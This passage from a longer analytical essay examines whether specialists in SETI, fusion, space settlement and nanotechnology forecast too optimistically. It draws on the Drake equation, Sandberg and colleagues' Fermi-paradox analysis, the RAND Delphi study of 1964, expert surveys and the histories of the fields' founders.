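The first six factors multiplied together give the number of detectable civilizations that appear each year. With these values, that rate is between 0.02 and 0.5, so N is between 20 and 50,000,000. The participants simplified the rate to about one a year, which makes N roughly equal to L. If civilizations stay detectable for 10,000 years on average, about 10,000 are detectable at any time. Rounding the rate up to one at least doubled the estimate, but this matters little compared with the uncertainty in L.

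The participants had some astronomical evidence for the first factors. For fl and fi they had one example, the Earth, and they assumed that life and intelligence appear wherever they can. Drake later thought that about ten stars form each year and that the share of stars with planets should rise from the traditional 0.5 to 0.8. Together, these corrections to the astronomical factors raise N by a factor of 16.

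### How modest optimism multiplies

Suppose three astronomers fill in the equation. One takes middle values, a hopeful colleague doubles every value, and a cautious colleague halves them.

| Factor | Cautious | Middle | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| R* | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| fp | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| ne | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| fl | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| fi | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| fc | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| L | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
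| N | 0.3 | 40 | 5,120 |

The hopeful astronomer's N is 128 times the middle one and about 16,000 times the cautious one. The factor of 128 comes from seven doublings. An expected number of 0.3 means that the Galaxy probably contains no detectable civilization. Yet the hopeful and cautious astronomers differ only fourfold on any single factor, a small disagreement about something as poorly understood as the origin of life.

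The gap is this large only because each astronomer is either optimistic about every factor or pessimistic about every factor. Someone who was optimistic about planets and pessimistic about intelligence would get a value of N near the middle. Astronomers who are optimistic about every factor get the largest values, and if a large N draws people into SETI, such optimists will make up a larger share of the field than of astronomers in general.

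### Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on being alone

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the large number of civilizations that many people expect and the lack of any sign of them. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argued that the conflict comes from using a single number for each uncertain factor. Drexler also proposed the molecular assembler.

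"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates the problem with point estimates using nine invented factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor takes its average of 0.1, the chance of a civilization at a given star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then contain about 100 civilizations on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 4 in 10^44. But when each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. A few draws close to zero make the product tiny, and high draws cannot make up for them because none can exceed 0.2.

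They then applied the idea to the real equation in two ways. First, they collected published estimates of each factor and recombined them at random. The published values of N ranged from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64% of them were above 100. The recombined values had a median of 100, but many were far lower.

For the second calculation, they chose their own range for each factor. The widest by far was for the origin of life, because nobody knows how large a volume of suitable chemicals it needs, or how likely the right molecules are to assemble in it. They centred their estimate on one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Finally, they took into account that nobody has seen any sign of another civilization.

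| Basis of the calculation | Chance that we are alone in the Galaxy | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimates, recombined | 30% | 10% |
| Their own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| Their own ranges, allowing for the lack of any sign | 53% to 99.6% | 39% to 85% |

The mean N in the second calculation was 27 million and the median was 0.32. An optimist who quotes the mean and a pessimist who quotes the median could therefore hold the same beliefs about N.

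The 52% depends heavily on the range for the origin of life. The fraction of suitable planets where life begins cannot exceed one, so values above the centre of the range add almost nothing to N, while values not far below it imply an empty Galaxy. With a spread as wide as 50 orders of magnitude, nearly half the probability falls low enough to imply this. The result therefore mostly reflects a judgement that we are enormously ignorant about the origin of life. Scientific American's *Maybe Life in the Cosmos Is Rare After All* supports that judgement, arguing that if the path from chemistry to biology is long and complicated, fewer than one planet in a trillion trillion may ever produce life.

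In *When Will We Find the Extraterrestrials?* (2009), Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute in California, made the usual opposing argument that life seems to start easily, because it appeared almost as soon as the Earth could support it. He cited signs of bacteria in rocks 3.5 billion years old, though he admitted that one planet proves nothing. Sandberg and colleagues replied to this kind of argument with a point from the physicists Brandon Carter and William McCrea. Observers can only find themselves on a planet where life began early enough for them to evolve, so an early start on Earth is weaker evidence than it looks.

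Another objection is that the factors may not be independent. Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel showed that strong enough correlations would affect some conclusions drawn from the Fermi paradox. Sandberg and colleagues tested two possible causes of such correlations, the spread of life between planets and bursts of radiation that sterilize whole regions, and found only modest effects.

The recombined estimates are also open to selection bias, because they measure disagreement only among people who chose to write about the Drake equation. If sceptics seldom write about it, the collection is missing low values, and 30% understates the chance that we are alone.

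### How much of the search astronomers have done

In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018) measured the search's progress in an eight-dimensional space. Three dimensions give a transmitter's position, and the others are sensitivity, frequency, bandwidth, polarization and how often a signal repeats. They defined a complete search as one that would detect any transmitter as powerful as the planetary radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, anywhere in the sky, out to roughly the distance of the Galaxy's centre.

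By this standard, the main radio searches up to 2018 had covered about 6 parts in a billion billion. If the whole search space were the Earth's oceans, astronomers would have examined about 8,000 litres. Wright and colleagues called the estimate quite generous, since they assumed that the search software would have noticed types of signal it may have missed. Even if coverage had grown a millionfold since then, the fraction would be only about 6 in a trillion.

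The boundaries are partly arbitrary. Reducing the maximum distance to a tenth would make the fraction roughly a hundred times greater. Jill Tarter and colleagues used different boundaries in 2010, and *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) converts their results to between 0.07 millilitres and 2,100 litres of seawater, depending on how long a transmitter lasts.

Margot's limit of one star in 16,000 is consistent with these tiny fractions because it covers only powerful transmitters in one band. Wright and colleagues also counted the frequencies and times that nobody has checked, and the weaker signals from distant stars. They calculated that a Breakthrough Listen search of 692 stars could not have ruled out one-megawatt transmitters spread about a light year apart.

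Sandberg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by calculating probabilities. A search of 1,000 stars that found nothing would raise their estimated probability that we are alone in the Galaxy only from 52% to 53%. The estimate reaches 99.6% only if they also assume that civilizations would spread between the stars and that we would have noticed. Wright and colleagues doubt that assumption, because most places on Earth show no obvious trace of humans even though people could reach them.

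### Detection dates from Drake and Shostak

Drake wrote in his 1992 book that he fully expected to witness the discovery of extraterrestrial intelligence before 2000. According to a review in the Los Angeles Times (1992), his optimism rested on the assumption that 1% of civilizations last a billion years. That 1% alone would make the average lifetime at least 10 million years. The reviewer could not tell whether Drake was writing as a scientist or a salesman. NASA's $100 million search had begun the month before the review, and Congress cancelled it in 1993.

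Shostak derived his dates more methodically. He assumed that the speed of searching would double every 18 months, because it depended on computers, and that astronomers would observe suitable stars in order of distance until they had covered enough to expect one civilization among them. He took N, the number of civilizations, from well-known estimates. Carl Sagan's estimate of a couple of million gave a detection by 2015, Isaac Asimov's 670,000 gave 2023, and Drake's 10,000 gave 2027.

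With doublings this fast, even a large error in N changes the date only a little. Sagan's N was 200 times Drake's, a difference of between seven and eight doublings, or about 12 years. Selection on belief therefore has a limited effect on the date too. Suppose people's estimates of N typically differ from the average by a factor of 100 in either direction. In the earlier model, with 10% of people entering the field and a correlation of 0.3, the field's typical N is about 11 times too high, which makes its date only about five years too early.

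People who think N is below one have a much larger effect on the forecast, because they would give no detection date. In Live Science's *Proof of Aliens Could Come Within 25 Years, Scientist Says*, Shostak said his values, which ranged from 10,000 to a million, came "from people who have started and worked on SETI". The median of the recombined published estimates was 100, which would move his detection date from 2027 to about 2037 if the doublings continued. In 30% of cases, the Galaxy would probably have nobody to detect. Because Shostak left out the lower values, his forecast gave a date without allowing for that possibility.

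The number of stars is also a problem. He expected astronomers to have examined the nearest million star systems by 2027. But 10,000 civilizations among 200 billion stars is one for every 20 million, so a million stars would probably include none. His calculation works only if astronomers can rule out about 95% of stars in advance.

*When Will We Achieve Contact?*, a 2004 editorial by H. Paul Shuch of the SETI League, an association that supports such searches, criticized Shostak's forecast. Shuch accepted that one can project the number of stars surveyed, but not the behaviour of whoever might be transmitting. Shostak had assumed that every transmitter was detectable, ignoring its power, its frequency and the times it was switched off. Shuch attributed the date to the SETI Institute's need for donors to its new Allen Telescope Array, though he also treated the forecast as sincere enough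 to argue with. Shuch himself believed that the universe was full of life, much of it intelligent, so a strong belief in the goal does not always produce an early forecast.

| Forecast | Date | Delay ratio in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drake, 1992 | Before 2000 | 4.3 |
| Shostak and a co-author, 2003 | 2025 | 1.0 |
| Shostak, 2009, "within two dozen years" | 2033 | 0.7 |
| Shostak, 2014, "within two dozen years" | 2038 | 0.5 |
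| Shostak, 2020 | 2036 | 0.4 |

The 2003 date comes from Mayell (2003), in *Alien Life?*, and the 2020 date from an online discussion reported by Science Times (2024). In 2009 Shostak bet everyone in his audience a cup of coffee on the result. In 2014 he again gave an interval of two dozen years, so his predicted date slipped by five years in five years, as fusion dates used to do. In 2020 he moved it slightly earlier, citing the steady improvement of computers.

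In June, Mogensen (2026) reported another null result in *Search for alien technology on interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS comes up empty*. In September, Starr (2026) wrote in *Astronomers Searched 33 Planetary Systems For Alien Signals. One Caught Their Attention* that there were still no concrete signs of alien life.

Shostak can reasonably blame part of the delay on a lack of money. The Allen Telescope Array was meant to have 350 dishes, but it shut down for lack of funds in 2011 and still had 42 dishes in 2014. That year he said his estimate depended on continued funding, according to Hot Air's *I think we'll find E.T. within two dozen years* (2014). In 2009 he had also said that completing the array depended on funding, but he named no budget for the forecast. Universe Today's *We've Been Listening for Ten Years. Here's What We Heard* puts NASA's spending on such searches between 1994 and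 2024 at $5.57 million, adjusted for inflation.

The search seems to have fallen behind his schedule. By his count, astronomers had carefully examined fewer than 1,000 stars over a wide range of frequencies by 2009. Doubling every 18 months would have brought the total to about 2.5 million by 2026. Margot's team covered about 70,000 stars in ten years, in a single band. Other teams have added more, but a forecast that relies on faster computers also depends on telescopes to supply them with data.

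### Simpson, Mayr and the split between physicists and biologists

The best-known published objections came from evolutionary biologists. Simpson (1964), a leading palaeontologist, remarked that the new science of extraterrestrial life had yet to show that its subject existed, and that many of the people discussing it were not biologists. He called the search "a gamble at the most adverse odds with history" (quoted on daviddarling.info). He argued that humans resulted from a long chain of particular causes, and that a different chain would not have led to us.

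This argument is strong against finding humans elsewhere but weaker against finding another species with radio, since quite different animals might become intelligent by another route. Simpson considered that possibility and still thought contact very unlikely. Ernst Mayr reached the same conclusion in his 1995 article "Can SETI Succeed? Not Likely". According to Counterbalance, an educational website, he listed eight conditions for success and judged six of them highly improbable. If each of the six had a chance of one in 100, all of them would hold on one planet in a trillion, and the Galaxy would probably contain no other such planet.

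The dispute is mainly about fi, the share of living planets where intelligence evolves. A contributor to *Life In The Universe*, a NASA conference volume, rejected the assumption that life tends to become more complex and so eventually intelligent. Shostak answered in 2009 that some pressures favour intelligence, since predators and prey try to outwit each other and a clever talker may attract a mate much as a peacock's tail does. He also reported an awkward reply from the palaeontologist Niles Eldredge, who, when asked whether dinosaurs might have built radios if an asteroid had not killed them, said they had already had 150 million years to become intelligent.

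These exchanges gave rise to the claim that physicists are optimists about extraterrestrial intelligence and biologists are pessimists. There are well-known exceptions on both sides. Ornstein's *A biologist looks at the numbers* (1982) recounts the physicist Frank Tipler's argument that any advanced civilization would have filled the Galaxy with self-copying machines, which we could not have missed. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris believes that evolution elsewhere would produce creatures much like humans, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Are Humans Freaks of Nature?*, but he called his book on the subject *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*.

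The claim would matter for selection bias even if it were only roughly true. Radio astronomers best understand the first factors of the Drake equation, which are now the least uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues put the uncertainty in the rate of star formation at less than one order of magnitude, and in the origin of life at 200 orders of magnitude. Chemists and biologists know more than SETI's insiders about the factors that determine whether anyone is there. An outsider who doubts fusion forecasts may know less about reactors than the insiders do, but SETI's insiders cannot dismiss Simpson and Mayr on those grounds.

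The views of a few famous people are still poor evidence of what members of two professions think, because people without a strong opinion seldom publish one. The survey of astrobiologists and other scientists in the next section is better evidence.

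## Questionnaires that compare specialists with other people

Questionnaires give mixed evidence on whether specialists are more hopeful than other people. In two technology surveys from Germany and Austria, respondents who rated themselves as top experts were more optimistic than the rest. But astrobiologists and other scientists were about equally likely to agree that life probably exists beyond Earth. An older American study collected predicted dates for several of the goals in this report, but its design makes it hard to separate specialists from everyone else.

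Questionnaires avoid much of the publicity bias in published forecasts, but researchers still choose whom to ask and how to word the questions, and both choices can affect the answers.

### The RAND forecasts of 1964

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) covered fusion, space settlement, contact with extraterrestrials and machine intelligence in one exercise. Gordon and Helmer ran it at RAND, a research organization that advised the American military. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. The respondents included 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, 12 economists and five writers. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke took part, as did William Pickering, who directed the laboratory that built America's first satellite.

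Gordon and Helmer divided the respondents into six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14.5 people answered each one. The science panel worked as follows:

1. Members listed inventions that they thought the world urgently needed and could achieve within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the replies to 49 items.
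2. Members gave the probability that each item would arrive in each of several periods. Gordon and Helmer used these to work out the year by which each member gave it even odds.
3. They told the panel which 10 items it broadly agreed on, chose 17 of the others for further questions, and asked members with unusual dates for their reasons.
4. They circulated the minority's reasons and asked for dates again.

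For some items, Gordon and Helmer gave the median date and the range containing the middle half of the answers. They summarized others in descriptions of the world the panels expected in 1984, 2000 and 2100. The lists are in date order, which narrows down a few of the medians.

| Goal | Panel | Median date (middle half of answers) | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Science and automation | 1970s | Achieved, but reliable grammar took decades longer |
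| Permanent lunar base for ten people | Space | By 1984 | No base |
| Controlled fusion power | Science | 1986 (1980–2000) | No fusion electricity |
| Landing people on Mars | Space | 1990 or earlier | No landing |
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | Automation | 1990 (1984–2000) | No machine did so by 2000 |
| Making rocket fuel and raw materials on the Moon | Space | 1990 (1980–2020) | Not done |
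| Two-way contact with extraterrestrials | Science and space | By 2100 | No signal |

The fusion forecast allowed 22 years, so its delay ratio in 2026 is 2.8. The summary for 2000 lists fusion as a source of new energy, so the panel apparently meant usable power rather than just a laboratory result. In 1976 the American fusion planners also allowed 22 years for their level III demonstration reactor. The science panel's 31 final topics ranged from desalination to telepathy, which means few of its members can have been fusion specialists. They were still about as hopeful as the people who later ran the programme, so selection into fusion research cannot explain this shared optimism.

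The space dates came from a panel that Gordon and Helmer called "our space specialists". Its members gave remarkably similar dates for events less than 15 years away, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable that the specialists expected to keep. If so, the panel was partly reporting its own schedule, as people often do when they commit the planning fallacy. The panel also answered while NASA's budget was still rising towards its 1965 peak.

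A minority on the space panel objected. Some expected no fuel production on the Moon for at least 50 years, because carrying the machinery there would cost too much. Others expected no permanent base on Mars for at least as long, because supplying it would be extremely difficult. Both forecasts have been right so far. Gordon and Helmer circulated these reasons, but the panel's median forecast for lunar fuel production stayed at 1990.

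Specialists and other people can be compared directly only where two panels considered the same item. The automation panel expected machine translation slightly later than the science panel did, but it was asked about a harder task, translation with correct grammar. For a direct link between a human brain and a computer that would extend the person's intelligence, the automation panel gave an earlier median, 2010 against 2020. This ten-year gap means little, because at least a quarter of each panel put the link centuries away or said it would never happen.

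### How the method shaped the dates

Small changes in wording moved the dates more than any difference between panels did. For the item about IQ tests, Gordon and Helmer first asked when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then asked about a machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and the median answer was 1995. When they explained that "understands" meant only answering printed questions in English, perhaps with diagrams, the median moved to 1990 and the middle half of the answers were all 2000 or earlier.

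Over three rounds of Gordon and Helmer's questionnaire, the median date for the wide use of personality-changing drugs moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question, but panel members had also seen one another's answers and some had left, so the effects of these changes cannot be separated. A difference of a few years between specialists and outsiders therefore means little unless both groups answered the same question at the same stage.

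The study's first questionnaire asked only for inventions that the respondent considered feasible within 50 years, so a goal that everyone thought hopeless never entered the list. Just over half of the respondents worked for RAND or advised it. In the science panel, 47% of participants answered only one questionnaire and about 8% answered all four. If the people who found the exercise fanciful were more likely to stop replying, the final medians would be too early, but nobody recorded why people stopped.

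Over the feedback rounds, the range containing the middle half of the answers shrank to about five eighths of its original width. Members may have learned from one another's reasons, or they may have moved towards the group. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that their method replaced the pressure of a meeting with a milder, anonymous social pressure. The first answers are the most useful for testing selection, because later ones partly reflect socialization.

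The RAND results help estimate the spread of opinion in the earlier model. For an item with a median date of 2000, the middle half of the answers typically ran from 1988 to 2024, or 24 to 60 years ahead with a median of 36. On a logarithmic scale, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.68, close to the 0.7 assumed in the worked example. Before feedback narrowed the answers, it was probably nearer 1.1. At 1.1, a correlation of 0.3 between belief and entry would reduce a 40-year median to 22 years for the field, instead of the 28 years found with 0.7. RAND's respondents had already chosen their careers, so these figures are only a rough guide to what students think before they choose.

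The ranges in individual forecasts were also too narrow. For each item, three of the panels also gave a date by which they were 90% confident it would have happened. That date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the date by which they gave it even odds. If fusion followed this pattern, a typical member of the science panel was 90% sure that it would arrive by about 2004.

Gordon and Helmer asked the weapons panel when each weapon would arrive if existing policy continued, when it would arrive if the government began a crash programme, and when they actually expected it. For more than half of the weapons, the panel expected a crash programme to cut the wait by at least half. The dates they actually expected were about 30% less precise than the forecasts based on existing policy, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the need to guess whether the crash programme would happen. The science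 and space panels gave only unconditional dates, so nobody can tell how much of their optimism was about engineering and how much was about money.

### Scoring the forecasts and choosing a panel

In *The Delphi Method*, a later guide to the technique, Gordon reviewed the 1964 results and counted automated translation, organ transplants and oral contraceptives among the accurate forecasts, and fusion power and a Mars landing among the big misses. Bauman (2020), in a short RAND retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, also counts translation as a success. Both lists record whether something eventually happened but largely ignore when, which makes forecasts that were decades too early look more accurate than they were.

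The forecasters sometimes expected too little change. The population panel expected about 5.1 billion people in 2000 and 8 billion by 2100, but as Bauman points out, there were already 7.8 billion in 2020. The panel underestimated growth because it expected birth control to spread faster than it did, or death rates to fall more slowly. Its forecast was too pessimistic if population growth counts as progress, but for anyone who hoped growth would slow, it was too optimistic, like the fusion and space forecasts.

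Gordon warns that a Delphi panel's answers do not predict those of a larger population, or even of another panel. Organizers usually find knowledgeable people by searching publications, asking institutions for names and having the experts they find recommend others. He notes that searching publications misses people who have not published, and that recommendations can lead to a clique. Both methods would also carry over to the panel any selection in the field. Someone who left fusion research because it seemed hopeless is unlikely to appear in recent publications or to be recommended by those who stayed.

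His example is a panel on the date of a Mars landing. Alongside rocket scientists and geologists, he would invite people who think sending a crew might be a bad idea. He imagines one of them predicting a late landing because robots can do the same work, so there is little reason to pay for a crew. Specialists in rocket design could easily overlook that argument because it is about demand rather than engineering.

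Most panels have 15 to 35 members, too few to reliably detect a moderate selection effect. In the worked example with a correlation of 0.3, insiders expect success in about 28 years and those who stayed out expect it in about 42. A survey would need about 50 people in each group to detect this gap four times out of five. With 15 in each group, it would detect the gap only about one time in three. So a small Delphi study that finds no difference between specialists and others is weak evidence that there is none.

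### Self-rated experts in Germany and Austria

In 1964 Gordon and Helmer regretted that less informed answers had diluted well-informed ones. They suggested that future respondents should answer every question and rate their own competence on each. One of their respondents preferred one expert's opinion to that of several experts diluted by "incompetent guessers".

*Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) compares respondents by their self-rated knowledge in two national technology surveys, the German Delphi of 1993 and the Austrian Delphi of 1998. Tichy concluded that self-rating is a suitable way to identify experts, but that the top experts tended to be too optimistic. Optimism rose with self-rated knowledge and was strongest among top experts who worked in business rather than in universities or government.

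Tichy attributed the top experts' optimism to their personal involvement in the technologies and to their underestimating how hard it is to turn an idea into a working product and get people to use it. Forecasts of space settlement contain similar errors about engineering and demand. The top experts were also the most hopeful about how innovative the developments would be and about the chances of leading in their commercial use. Technical knowledge is of limited help in judging those chances, which depend on competitors and customers.

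Selection on belief, socialization and the planning fallacy would each make optimism rise with expertise. Optimism might also have affected the ratings, since a generally confident person may claim more knowledge and predict an earlier date.

Tichy's other results help separate these causes. In the earlier model, selection on belief produces the widest gap where opinion varies most, presumably for the most pioneering ideas. But Tichy found stronger optimism for the least pioneering innovations and for changes in how work is organized. Few people doubt that such things are possible, but insiders could easily underestimate how long others will take to adopt them. This result fits Tichy's explanation better than selection, although it would be weaker evidence if the pioneering items were so hard that even their experts were cautious.

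The contrast between business and universities is harder to interpret. Funding incentives could explain it, but people who go into business with a technology may also have already believed in it more strongly.

The surveys also don't prove that the top experts were wrong wherever they differed from others. Tichy wrote four years after the Austrian survey and nine after the German one, before many of the forecasts had come due. A more optimistic group may know more, as NASA's staff did about the Moon landing in 1960. Tichy's advice allows for this, since he recommended recruiting a fair mixture of experts with different levels of knowledge and different employers. He thought a Delphi study was better suited to that than a small panel of specialists.

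### Astrobiologists and other scientists

The most direct test of selection on belief compares astrobiologists, who study the origin and possible distribution of life in the universe, with scientists in other fields. In *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*, Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues tested the common suspicion that optimists are more likely to become astrobiologists. They also tested whether physicists are more optimistic than biologists.

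Four anonymous surveys ran between February and June 2024. In each, respondents chose one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", to the statement that a certain kind of life is likely to exist somewhere in the universe. Both groups received the statement about basic life, but only astrobiologists received those about complex and intelligent life. "Intelligent" meant having mental abilities at least comparable to those of humans.

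| Kind of life | Who answered | Response rate | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 521 astrobiologists | About 44% | 86.6% | Under 2%, with 0.4% strongly |
| Basic | 534 other scientists | 38.2% | 88.4% | 2.4% strongly |
| Complex | Astrobiologists | 36.9% | 67.4% | Not compared here |
| Intelligent | Astrobiologists | 37.9% | 58.2% | 10.2% |

Astrobiologists were slightly less likely than other scientists to agree that basic life exists elsewhere, but the difference could be due to chance. Allowing for the usual margin of error, the true rate of agreement among astrobiologists could be anywhere from about six percentage points lower than among other scientists to about two points higher.

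The earlier model gives an estimate of the expected gap. Suppose belief in extraterrestrial life follows a bell curve, one scientist in ten becomes an astrobiologist, and belief has a correlation of 0.3 with entering the field. If 88.4% of the other scientists agree with the statement, about 97% of astrobiologists should. Even with a correlation of 0.1, about 92% should. Both figures are outside the margin of error. Among the people surveyed, belief in basic life therefore seems to have had little influence on who entered the field.

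The groups did differ in strong disagreement. About 2 astrobiologists and 13 other scientists strongly disagreed with the statement, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Vickers and colleagues tentatively suggest that astrobiologists are less likely than others to disagree, but no more likely to agree. Perhaps selection keeps out the few people who are sure there is nothing to find and has little effect on anyone else. That would matter more in a field where many people think the goal is impossible, as most chemists and physicists apparently thought of molecular assemblers in the 1990s.

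### What the astrobiology survey leaves open

Vickers and colleagues offer a different reason for the small effect. They defined astrobiologists broadly, including people such as chemists who study how life began on Earth. Very few of the people surveyed had careers that assume extraterrestrial life exists, so most were adjacent experts rather than insiders in the terms used here. A chemist can study the origin of life without being interested in whether life also began elsewhere, whereas someone who searches for radio signals has presumably considered whether anyone is sending them. The survey is good evidence against a large selection effect in astrobiology as a whole, but weak evidence about SETI.

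The survey also asked only astrobiologists about intelligent life, the question that matters most to SETI, so their answers can't be compared with those of other scientists. Opinion varied most on this question. Agreement fell from 86.6% for basic life to 58.2% for intelligent life, and nearly a third of respondents were neutral. The comparison on basic life reveals little about selection, because almost nine in ten scientists already accept that statement, and a field that recruited only from those who accept it would look much like the rest of science.

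The survey found no significant difference between physicists and biologists, although the famous objections of Simpson and Mayr give the impression that biologists are more skeptical. Those objections were about intelligent life, whereas the scientists outside astrobiology answered only the question about basic life. A biologist could expect bacteria on many planets and still agree with Simpson that nothing like a human evolved on any of them. Among astrobiologists, agreement fell most between basic and complex life, so they apparently regard that as a bigger step than the one from complex to intelligent life. They seem more hopeful about the second step than Mayr was.

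The wording also hides differences in how confident respondents are. Someone who puts the probability at 60% and someone who is certain can both agree that intelligent life is "likely". A reader who accepted Sandberg and colleagues' ranges could agree that intelligent life probably exists somewhere in the universe, yet think we are slightly more likely than not to be alone in the Galaxy, where SETI's searches are concentrated. Anyone surveying SETI researchers would therefore need to ask for probabilities, and to ask about the Galaxy separately.

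Most invitees did not respond, including 62% of the other scientists. If people with a strong interest in alien life were more likely to reply, the other scientists who answered would be more hopeful than scientists in general, which would hide a selection effect. The response rates were similar enough that this probably did not reverse the result, though it could have reduced the gap between specialists and other scientists.

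Vickers and colleagues argue that confidence should depend on the evidence as well as on how many experts agree, and that moderate confidence in basic extraterrestrial life is justified. An anonymous reviewer objected that the evidence was effectively zero. To assess it, the team asked four people at the UK Centre for Astrobiology in Edinburgh, who discussed the matter for about 20 minutes and scored the evidence at 7 out of 10. The score is less surprising given that they counted indirect evidence and judged only whether life is likely to exist. But all four work at a centre devoted to the subject, as does one of the survey's co-authors. Four chemists or geologists from elsewhere would have been a better check on possible selection bias, which the main survey had carefully tested for.

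The team plans to repeat the surveys every five years. This would show whether opinion changes, but because the votes are anonymous, it could not show whether the same people became more hopeful or more hopeful people joined the field. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to survey students at entry, as suggested earlier, and follow them over time, including those who leave.

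## What histories show about who joined and who left

Many founders of SETI, molecular manufacturing and the space settlement movement cared about their goal long before they worked on it, often because of what they had read or watched when young. In fusion, the best-known critics spent years in the programme before criticising it, and most of them still hoped for a different kind of fusion reactor.

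The evidence on who joined and left these fields comes from interviews, biographies and obituaries, whose authors choose people with interesting lives. A physicist who joined a fusion laboratory because it was hiring, and left when the hiring stopped, is unlikely to appear in them. Such histories can show that belief drew particular people into a field, but not how common this was.

### Interviews with SETI's founders

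The sociologist David Swift interviewed the first SETI researchers for his book *SETI Pioneers* (1990). According to the description on AbeBooks, he wanted to know what in their personal development had predisposed them to the search. A review quoted there says that 16 interviewees all answered the same 71 questions. Publishers Weekly puts the number at 17, mostly American, and mentions physicists, electrical engineers and an aerospace physician among the people the field attracted.

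Swift asked everyone the same questions, which makes the answers easier to compare than memoirs, but had no comparison group outside the field. Suppose 12 of 16 founders had recalled a childhood fascination with life on other planets. Even if they were a random sample of SETI researchers, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 48% to 93%. Many astronomers who never searched for signals may have had the same fascination.

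Individual stories often begin with science fiction. The Sun's *Out There* traces Seth Shostak's interest in aliens to the science-fiction films he watched as a child in the 1950s. In *No Longer Science Fiction*, Shuch recalls hearing about Frank Drake's first search in the summer of 1960, around the time he began reading science fiction. But Jill Tarter, who later led the SETI Institute's research, has told interviewers that a colleague at Berkeley recruited her as a student because she could program the old computer he had acquired for a search.

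A childhood interest in aliens is also different from a belief that astronomers will soon detect them. Shuch, the critic who rejected Shostak's detection date, thought the universe was full of life. Cocconi and Morrison argued in 1959 that the chance of success was hard to estimate, but that it was zero if nobody searched. A person could join SETI for that reason and expect to find nothing. Swift's *SETI as a Science* listed the questions that made the field harder than most new ones, including whether the phenomenon exists and when to expect results.

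The historian Lawrence Squeri compares SETI with religion in his book *Waiting for Contact*, and Foreword Reviews' *They Believe* describes the fervour of SETI's founders as having much in common with religious impulses. Such fervour would make people slow to leave after decades without a signal. It is weaker evidence of the odds of detecting a signal they would have given when they joined, which none of these sources records.

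### From space colonies to nanotechnology

The historian Patrick McCray follows Gerard O'Neill and Eric Drexler in *The Visioneers*. A visioneer develops a radical technology in some detail and also promotes it. According to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Visioneers* (2013), a visioneer also protects the community that forms around the idea. O'Neill's and Drexler's communities overlapped from the start because Drexler belonged to both.

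Drexler studied space colonies as a student at MIT in the 1970s and was something of a protégé of O'Neill, according to The Space Review. Reason's *Premature Prophets* adds that he sat on the board of the L5 Society, which wanted a colony in orbit by 1995. According to Times Higher Education's *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray*, both men wanted to refute *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report which warned that a growing population would run up against the planet's finite resources. O'Neill proposed leaving the planet, and Drexler proposed getting far more out of its materials. Drexler was therefore looking for a way around resource limits before he turned to nanotechnology.

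In a 1992 interview, *Nanotechnology*, Drexler described how he entered the field. As an undergraduate, he read about the molecular machines that biologists were finding in cells and wondered what people could build with better tools. The interviewer remembered him saying that the whole idea had seemed very long-term when he first became interested. Drexler replied that laboratory tools had since improved and that he had begun to study the first steps, some of which looked achievable within a few years. He appears to have joined because he thought the goal was possible, and only later to have decided that parts of it were near. Selection on belief can explain the first opinion, but learning or socialization would have to explain the second.

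In the same interview Drexler said he knew of nobody who had looked closely at molecular manufacturing, and understood the physics, who doubted that it would be a dominant technology of the twenty-first century. That may have been true of the people he knew, but few sceptics will spend months studying a proposal they think impossible, so the people who had looked closely were mostly people who had found it plausible to begin with. In *Critique of Nanotechnology*, a 1990 debate with Drexler in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, the journalist Simson Garfinkel writes that when he showed Drexler's papers to chemists and physicists he respected, many laughed and others refused to comment.

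O'Neill's ideas also attracted Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, and the psychologist Timothy Leary, according to a review reprinted by Schweitzer Online. Brand later commissioned Garfinkel's critique after Garfinkel told him he did not believe in nanotechnology, so at least one enthusiast sought objections. The popular science magazine *Omni*, which sold more than a million copies a month in the early 1980s, linked space settlement and nanotechnology for a wider public, according to *Reason*. Peter Diamandis, who sat on the Foresight Institute's board and the committee that reviewed molecular manufacturing in 2006, had founded a student space society in 1980.

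This overlap limits what the four fields' records can prove. If the same hopeful people forecast both orbital colonies and molecular assemblers, the two sets of missed dates partly reflect one group's general optimism and provide less evidence than two separate tests would.

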